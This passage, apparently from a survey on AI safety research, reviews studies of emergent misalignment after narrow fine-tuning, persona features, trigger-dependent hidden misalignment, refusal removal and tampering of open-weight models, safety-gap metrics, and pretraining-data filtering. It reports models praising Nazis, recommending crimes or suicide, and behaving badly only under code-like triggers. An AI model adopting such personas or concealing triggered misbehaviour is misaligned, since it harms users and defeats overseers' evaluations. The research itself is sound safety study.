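Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so its effects persist, unlike those of steering, which last only while someone keeps altering the activations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far beyond the topic of the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model learnt to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

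Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code for the same requests did not make the model broadly misaligned, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either if the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seemed to matter more than the code itself.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Later studies mostly reuse the eight questions or a set of 44. Most count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment, as in EMERGE, and is also coherent. The questions ask, for example, how to make money quickly or what the model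 would do as ruler of the world. Few of them request anything harmful, so a malicious answer reflects harmful character more than harmful compliance.

### Rates in open-weight models

Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B-SFT on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. Before this training, the model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. One pass through any of the three datasets raised the share of misaligned answers above 40%. A random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, had roughly the same effect as the whole set, but 1% was not enough. So few examples about careers are unlikely to have taught the model what to answer about unrelated topics such as button batteries or world government.

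Some examples also contributed more to misalignment than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's contribution, then retrained the model on selected subsets. Training on one 5% subset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another 5% subset produced a rate of only 20%. The most influential examples for OLMo were often not the most influential for Llama or Qwen models.

This checkpoint comes before preference training, but two other studies tested finished chat models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four such models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained control copies on good advice in the same fields. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

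| Study | Model | Misaligned answers without bad training data | Misaligned answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B-SFT | Very rare | Over 40% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% to 0.4% | 22.9% to 27.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% to 0.4% | 20.7% to 26.7% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 0.4% | 16.7% to 27.5% |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25.4% to 35.0% |
| Askin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 81.2% to 86.2% |

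The same Llama model appears twice, with rates of about 25% and 83%. Different test questions probably explain much of the difference. Vetter and colleagues used the eight standard questions, while Askin and colleagues used prompts of the same kinds as their training data.

Askin and colleagues arranged their data in a grid of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a separate model on bad answers from each of the 12 cells and tested every model on all 12. Misalignment spread easily to new topics but less easily to new tasks. For example, when tutoring in any subject, a model trained on bad tutoring was much more misaligned than one trained on bad critiques. The exception was that misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, in both directions. Their main results are for Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama-3.1-8B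 and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

More than half of the questions in Paulo and colleagues' test ask for advice, so some of the 40% in the OLMo result may come from a habit of giving bad advice that carried over to new topics. Answers to the other questions, on subjects such as politics and the faults of humanity, are better evidence of a change in character.

### The persona explanation

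Training a model on bad advice about cars can make it recommend crime. The persona selection model suggests that this happens because the training makes the Assistant more like a character who would give such advice and who behaves badly in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers looked for such characters inside GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight fields, including health, law and mathematics, caused broad misalignment, as did fine-tuning it on insecure code. Matching datasets of correct answers did not have this effect. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money fast by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

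The researchers then compared activations before and after this training:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations while it processed pretraining text. This gave them 2.1 million features, each with its own direction in the activations.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
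3. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 leading features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models away from these features reduced their misalignment.
4. They examined which texts activated the ten features most strongly.

The feature with the largest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character. The feature was also active on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

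The toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model, and the size of the increase perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones. The feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when the proportion reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had amplified existing personas, because the autoencoder had learnt its features from pretraining text. The steering results support this conclusion, since steering changed the original model's behaviour without any bad examples. But an autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning can only represent changes in terms of the features it already has, so this comparison could easily have missed anything new that fine-tuning created.

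### Fine-tuning models without safety training

Safety training gave GPT-4o almost no protection against supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers. This fine-tuning made the safety-trained version and the helpful-only version, which had no safety training, about equally misaligned. The helpful-only version had already scored 7% for misalignment before the fine-tuning. If safety training had weakened the toxic persona, the helpful-only version should have been easier to corrupt.

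Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers rewarded two versions of o3-mini, a closed reasoning model, for giving wrong answers. Both became misaligned, but the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. The researchers suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, where the examples supply the bad answers. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a bad answer itself before it can be rewarded, so a model that does this more readily changes faster.

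Reinforcement learning is also better evidence that the misaligned persona was latent, because the model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to imitate. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a new identity, such as a "bad boy persona", whereas the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

### Persona features in open-weight models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on their four open-weight models. For each feature $i$, they computed

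$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the feature's average activation on the 44 questions, first in the model trained on bad advice and then in the control trained on good advice. Subtracting the control cancels any change that comes merely from training on medicine or law. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

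The researchers selected 126 features that seemed relevant and steered well-behaved models towards each of them. Only 25 caused coherent misalignment. The table shows the strongest feature in each model.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
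| Qwen2.5-7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% |

The 62% figure is the best result for one feature in one model. The researchers chose the feature and the steering strength using the same eight questions that produced the score, so the score might be lower on new questions. In the other three models, they also steered towards random features from the group that had changed most. These caused misalignment in no more than 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features, so the effect did not come from steering in general.

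The strongest Gemma feature is normally active when a user tries to talk the assistant into an "evil" mode. When steered with this feature, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, but it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. The feature may represent a request for an evil assistant as much as an evil character. If so, part of the 62% is closer to compliance with an imaginary request than to unprovoked malice.

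Misalignment seems to involve a weaker Assistant persona as well as a stronger harmful one. When Vetter and colleagues amplified a feature for the assistant's role in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, the model's misalignment rate fell from 22.9% to 1.7%.

### Tracing the features to pretraining documents

To find out where such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues measured how strongly one million web documents activated 23 of them. The documents came from an open corpus published by OLMo's developers, because the makers of the four models have not released their pretraining data. Many of the top documents described fictional villains, often on fan sites, or dealt with domination and abuse. Sarcasm features were active on texts about many different subjects that shared a mocking tone. Blogs and political opinion pieces were also common.

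A document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it, and these documents may never have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore tested whether training on them would cause misalignment. They turned web texts into answers to suitable questions, keeping the original content and tone. Models trained on this data gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate was also incoherent 32% of the time.

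Training produced more misalignment when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. The misalignment rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, compared with 4.0% when the documents were chosen at random. Both the content of the documents and the way the examples presented it evidently contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. On this view, a story about a villain teaches the model about villains, while a villainous answer from an assistant also teaches it that the assistant is a villain. The experiment can't confirm this, because the successful examples differed from the others in format and were also written by a language model.

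### Removing the persona during fine-tuning

Nadaf tested the explanation more directly by looking for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read each answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answer itself didn't change, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to compute a four-dimensional subspace (four directions and all their combinations) for each of four subjects.

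The overlap between two such subspaces is

$$\text{overlap}(U,W) = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U^{\top}W\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ and $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, $k$ is the number of columns in each, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared cosines between the columns of $U$ and those of $W$. Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, while random ones in this model would have about 4/5120, or 0.0008. The average overlap across the four subjects was 0.513, so medicine and programming, for example, shared much of the same contrast between reckless and cautious speakers.

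Nadaf then removed the shared part from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, or added it to the original model.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

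These results are strong evidence that the subspace can produce misalignment and that fine-tuning normally uses it. However, the model with the subspace removed did not learn to give the bad advice either, and a score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to be reckless about anything, in which case the result would do little to explain why recklessness spreads from one subject to others. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so either the fine-tuned model also had other ways to express it or the later removal was less effective.

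The subspace also came from a finished chat model, so although it existed before the bad training, Nadaf can't tell whether pretraining or post-training created it. One of the predictions also failed. The first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. After full training, though, the educational versions gave misaligned answers more often, at 4.5% to 8.0% compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary insecure-code versions.

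All of these measurements come from a single model. Nadaf cites supporting experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, in which removing a persona direction during fine-tuning also reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes.

### Misaligned models that call themselves aligned

If fine-tuning gave a model a single malicious character, one might expect the model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They asked each model 350 questions ten times, then had it read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and choose the one it resembled.

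| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer | Model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also differed in how often they identified their own harmful answers. When Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its answers beside an alternative, the model trained on financial advice identified its harmful answers as its own 99% of the time. The insecure-code model identified its harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its harmless ones 97% of the time. Early tests on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar difference.

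This does not rule out a malicious persona, since a deceitful character would also claim to be good. But if admitting harmfulness and denying it both count as evidence for such a persona, self-descriptions can't test the theory. Weckauff and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that some datasets change how a model behaves without much changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost perpendicular in every model. Asking a fine-tuned model whether it is aligned is therefore a poor safety test.

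### Is emergent misalignment ordinary generalisation?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that no general evil persona is necessary. On their account, fine-tuning affects a prompt more the closer it is to the training examples, as one would expect of any training. They measured this closeness in the starting model, before the bad training:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{a(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert a(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

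where $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the average activation for the training prompts. In a toy network with $\mu$ = (3, 4), a prompt at (4, 3) has a distance of 0.04 and one at (4, −3) has a distance of 1. The theory predicts more harmful answers to the first prompt.

The researchers tested the prediction on 822 prompts from real chatbot users, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts at a smaller distance tended to get more evil answers from the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.73. The starting models showed almost no such pattern. Distance probably predicts a single answer less well than this figure suggests, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and used the layer with the strongest correlation.

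Format also affected misalignment. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, lowered the misalignment rate in every case, by 52.5% on average. This agrees with Askin and colleagues' finding that the task matters more than the topic.

Another experiment is evidence against the idea that one direction explains all emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo 3.1 32B gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. These results may be compatible with Nadaf's, because a starting model could have a shared contrast between reckless and cautious speakers while different datasets move it in different directions.

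The argument against personas is weaker. Li and colleagues found that when they told four models to be evil, distance no longer predicted evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.08. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from adopting an evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, from +0.69 for Gemma to −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's was almost the same after fine-tuning, at −0.65. A malicious persona could also become more likely in some contexts than in others. Distance would then predict where the persona appears, and the persona would explain why the answers are malicious and not just wrong.

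### Misalignment from harmless text

Fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on mildly wrong mathematics solutions, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time. Training on the most absurd solutions raised this to over 60%.

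The researchers think the cause is a conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. In a second experiment, they taught each copy of the model a single false fact, for example about a recent event. One set of training examples asserted the false version, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and generally weakened the model's internal belief in the true version more. A character who states what it knows to be false is a liar, so this fits a persona explanation reasonably well. Yet persona vectors gave similar readings for both sets, so they did not predict which would cause more misalignment.

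Askin and colleagues passed misalignment from one model to another through filtered text. They had misaligned Llama models, the teachers, answer harmless prompts, and then removed any misaligned answers. An ordinary copy of Llama, the student, was misaligned 57.6% of the time after training on the remaining answers, up from 6.7% before. When the teachers answered only mathematics problems, the figure was 25.6%. The teachers' answers may have carried a signal that the filter could not detect, so this is not evidence that the harmful behaviour was latent in the student. It does mean that an open-weight model can become malicious after training on data that a careful person would approve.

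### Repairing a misaligned model

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on standard tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* says in one place that this takes 120 benign examples and in another that it takes 200. Fine-tuning on secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1% in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 insecure programs. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead cut them to 0.5%, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one fine-tuned on secure code. The unrelated examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour from spreading beyond code without fully undoing the model's tendency to write insecure programs.

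*Conditional misalignment*, by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, tests whether misalignment remains after such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400. Most of these came from two of the eight questions, and the original GPT-4o gave none.

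Mixing good and bad examples in the same training run hid much more:

| Share of insecure code in the mixture | Model | Standard questions | With the code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training on a mixture encourages the model to behave differently in different contexts, because it can fit all the examples by being helpful in conversation and harmful when code is involved. Dubiński and colleagues showed the same effect by training GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip. The experiments with insecure code also worked on DeepSeek-V3.1,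 an open-weight model.

The educational control from the original study also produced hidden misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code written for teaching purposes looked aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

Some repairs also seem to work in the original context. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any cell of their grid brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts. They also retrained misaligned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with an aligned teacher and tested them on the kinds of prompt that had corrupted them. Misalignment fell to about the original model's level. They did not search for unusual triggers, so a small amount of misalignment could remain, like the 0.41% in GPT-4o.

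### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason why alignment is fragile. A language model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as the compression of several datasets into one model with limited capacity. When new data disturbs the model, it gives up more of its fit to a small dataset than to a large one. In simplified form,

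$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the losses of fit to each. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. If pretraining used six trillion tokens and alignment six billion, a little further training would disturb the alignment a thousand times as much. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

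The theory predicts that a model with more alignment training will lose its alignment faster when trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started with better scores but fell faster and ended lower. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters were tested) and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama. If these trends continue, alignment will be easier to undo in larger open-weight models with more pretraining.

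The theorem assumes that the model has learnt all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and the latest data can have an outsized influence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues identify as its main theoretical weakness. In another experiment, they compared how easily a model could move back to an earlier checkpoint or forward to a later one. Training loss was always lower for moving back, but sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions also used different texts, one of which may have been easier to predict.

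Elasticity explains the loss of refusals better than it explains emergent misalignment. A model that returned to its pretrained behaviour would continue text without refusing, but it would not usually be malicious, since the pretrained OLMo-3-7B was rarely malicious on neutral prompts. Elasticity also can't explain why training on good advice leaves a model aligned while training on the same amount of bad advice makes it misaligned. An explanation of that difference has to include the content of the examples, as both the persona account and Li and colleagues' account do.

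The same reasoning may explain why repair is so easy. The bad advice comes from only a few thousand examples, compared with two million prompts in OLMo 3's instruction tuning, so it should be the first thing the model loses in further training.

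## Models released with their refusals removed

Anyone who has a model's parameters can alter them so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. Many people publish the results, usually under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". These models can help test whether refusals were hiding a malicious character or only limiting an otherwise decent assistant. A malicious character should appear even when users ask for nothing harmful, whereas a decent assistant should behave as before and simply help with more requests. Researchers have measured the increase in compliance in far more detail than the models' character.

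### How common these models are

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They found 12,360 repositories connected with removing refusals, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 held newly altered models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers and remain available if the original disappears, and the rest held merged models and datasets. About 89 newly altered models appeared each month until October 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

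Counts based on labels are lower. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated" in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, but that count includes two other labels.

None of these figures measures how much the models are used, because people run them on their own machines. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% of those projects as explicitly malicious. This classification refers to the software's purpose, so it is not evidence that the models have a malicious character.

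### How completely refusal can disappear

The gpt-oss models had seemed unusually resistant to harmful requests, and the smaller one refused even to write malicious examples for Zeng and colleagues. Before release, OpenAI tested what a determined adversary could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final version to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

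The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to simulate what an adversary with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing could do. The released model had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but after this training it scored above human experts. The training both removed refusals and taught biology, so some of the gain came from knowledge the model already had and some from new knowledge.

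Even so, the retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model on most of the tests and at best slightly ahead of other open-weight models. The researchers did not give those other models the same training, so its real lead may have been smaller. These comparisons date from 2025 and are of little use for judging the risks of later open-weight models.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 21 models with up to eight billion parameters. They tampered with each model in nine ways, some malicious and some meant to imitate innocent customisation. They scored the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each model, they report results for the most harmful version that lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test.

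Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The limit on lost knowledge mattered because a badly damaged model may agree to everything while giving little useful help. Without the limit, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. Because the researchers searched for the most harmful version of each model, the scores show what a persistent person could achieve, and a typical altered model may be less harmful.

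Post-training gave no consistent protection against tampering. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were usually somewhat less harmful after tampering than the pretrained versions (at four billion parameters, harmfulness under malicious tampering averaged 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the pretrained one). In the Llama 3 family, the instruction-tuned models were slightly more harmful. They refused about as often as the pretrained ones, but their harmful answers were better written and more useful. Instruction tuning can therefore make a model more dangerous once its refusals are gone.

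Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences against tampering. The most successful defence lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks without making the model much less capable. One carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, so defences may make casual tampering harder.

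Preliminary tests on two larger models gave similar results. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the eight-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

### The safety gap

A model that agrees to help with a weapon is more dangerous if it also knows how to make one. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two by multiplying a model's accuracy on hazardous subjects by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. They call the product effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the amount by which it rises when someone removes the safeguards:

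$$G = A_1C_1 - A_0C_0$$

Here $A$ is the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, and $C$ is the share of dangerous requests that it complies with. The subscript 0 refers to the released model and 1 to the altered one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of the biology questions correctly both before and after the alteration. Its compliance rose from 0% to 73%, so its safety gap was 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53.

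The table gives the biology results for the only deliberate method of removing refusals that the researchers applied at every model size. The last three columns can be calculated from their published accuracy and compliance rates, with small rounding differences.

| Model | Compliance before / after | Effective capability before | Effective capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% / 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
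| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% / 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% / 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% / 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% / 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% / 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% / 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% / 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% / 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

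Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This holds overall, but the gap dips at Llama 3.3 70B because the released model already complied with 18% of the dangerous requests. A gap can also be small because a model had few safeguards to lose. The two smallest Qwen models, for example, complied with about three quarters of the requests as released.

For the same reason, the gap can grow with refusals as well as with capability. Between the Qwen models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, it rises by 0.57. About 0.33 of this comes from the larger released model refusing more often, and 0.24 from higher effective capability after the alteration. The altered model's capability is therefore a better guide to misuse risk than the gap.

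The measure is also a rough proxy. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would still have an effective capability of about 0.25. The questions are harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the measure could be too high if models are worse at dangerous tasks than at these questions.

The results are still good evidence that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place. Removing the safeguards changed the Llama models' accuracy on the biology questions by at most one percentage point. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 86% of the dangerous biology requests after further training on only harmless answers, many of them explicit refusals. Its harmful compliance was therefore also latent, since those answers could not have taught it to help with weapons.

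Another way of removing refusals did even less damage to the rest of the model. It raised the compliance of Llama 3.1 8B to 98%, while its score on trivia questions fell only from 93% to 92%. By these measures, the result is the same assistant with fewer limits, though trivia scores don't measure changes in character.

### A model without safety training

OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, which had no safety training, offers some evidence about character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* classifies 7% of its answers as misaligned. In about half of these, the model responded to an innocent question about a problem in the user's life by recommending suicide, with detailed instructions. Most of the others were either unsolicited lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

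In the suicide cases, the user had not asked for harm, so the model was not complying with a harmful request. Yet its failures closely matched what it had learnt to provide on request, which included cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. The researchers think the compliance training caused these failures. The model seems to have learnt to produce certain kinds of harmful content and then produced them when users had not asked for them. A malicious character would presumably also have appeared in answers to questions about politics, power or the faults of humanity, but this model showed no general malice.

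Further training on harmless human-written data raised the misalignment score up to threefold, but most failures were of the same kinds as before. The model became broadly malicious only after training on bad advice or insecure code, which had the same effect on the safety-trained version.

The 7% depends heavily on the choice of questions. It is equivalent to failing about three of the 44 questions every time, and only four of the questions come from vulnerable users. The same model could have had a much higher failure rate on a test with more questions from such users. GPT-4o is also a closed model that was trained separately, so it may differ from an open-weight model that learnt to refuse and then had its refusals removed.

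### Side effects in a betting task

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested the common claim that removing a model's refusals leaves everything else unchanged. It compared two altered models from the same publisher, one based on a Gemma 4 model and the other on a Qwen3 model, with their originals. Each model read the same briefings about 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall in the coming weeks. With 18 weeks of data and five attempts at each prediction, the four models made 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused this task, so any difference between them and the altered models was a side effect.

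The altered models were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). When asked for the best argument against their own decision, they wrote an average of 4.0 more words for Gemma and 7.4 more for Qwen, but used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

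The altered models still followed the instructions well, so general damage is unlikely to explain their optimism. The period's rising share prices can't explain the difference either, because both versions of each model received the same evidence. It is less clear whether removing refusals caused the optimism, because Fafuła compared each original only with a version without refusals. An unrelated alteration of the same size might have had a similar effect.

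The study is a single-author draft that tested two model families on one narrow task. Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the main data, and only the one about optimism held up as planned. The results for wordiness and uncertain language are exploratory. They suggest that an altered model can make different decisions from the original on subjects unrelated to refusal. However, optimism about share prices is different from malice, and the task gave a malicious character little chance to appear.

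### Cheerful help with harmful plans

Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, described to NPR the "bubbly persona" of some altered models, which will praise a user's idea of building a bomb. He found this encouragement more worrying than the information itself, especially for an isolated user. This is only an anecdote, but the behaviour fits a helpful assistant without limits better than a villain. The user proposes the bomb, and the model responds with the enthusiasm an ordinary chat model might show for a harmless plan. This resembles extreme sycophancy, which can do serious harm without malice.

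Trait scores would be a better test, but neither Fafuła nor the three teams that measured compliance and capability report scores for evil or similar traits in altered models. Zeng and colleagues came closest when they scored the fine-tuned relative of gpt-oss-20b that they extracted their evil vector from. It often played a malicious character when told to, but its scores came from answers given under instructions to be malicious or to be the opposite, so they do not show how the model behaves without such instructions.

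The obvious experiment is to ask an original model and its altered version the same innocent questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and compare their evil scores. The comparison would need care, because published models can differ in more than their refusals. Fafuła had to discard a run of the altered Gemma model after finding that an outdated formatting file had garbled its instructions. A fault like that could produce a difference in trait scores without any change in character.

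## Changing the pretraining data

Removing a model's refusals exposes what it learnt in pretraining, so some researchers try to change what models learn at that stage. They remove or rewrite harmful text, or add examples of good conduct, then train a model from scratch. These experiments cost far more than tests on finished models, but they can show whether particular text causes particular behaviour.

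### What models read about AI

Pretraining text includes many stories and essays in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from them might come to treat such behaviour as normal for an AI assistant, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model processed about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, but the four differed in what they read about AI:

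- The unfiltered model learnt from the text as it was.
- The filtered model learnt from text with most discussion of AI removed. A keyword filter rejected any document that named an AI company or a famous fictional machine such as HAL 9000, or that mentioned both an intelligent machine and a word such as "kills" or "manipulates". It rejected 9.3% of the web documents.
- The bad-AI model learnt from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that make harmful choices. These added about 1% to the tokens.
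- The good-AI model learnt from the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of synthetic text in which AI systems make good choices, often after considering a harmful one.

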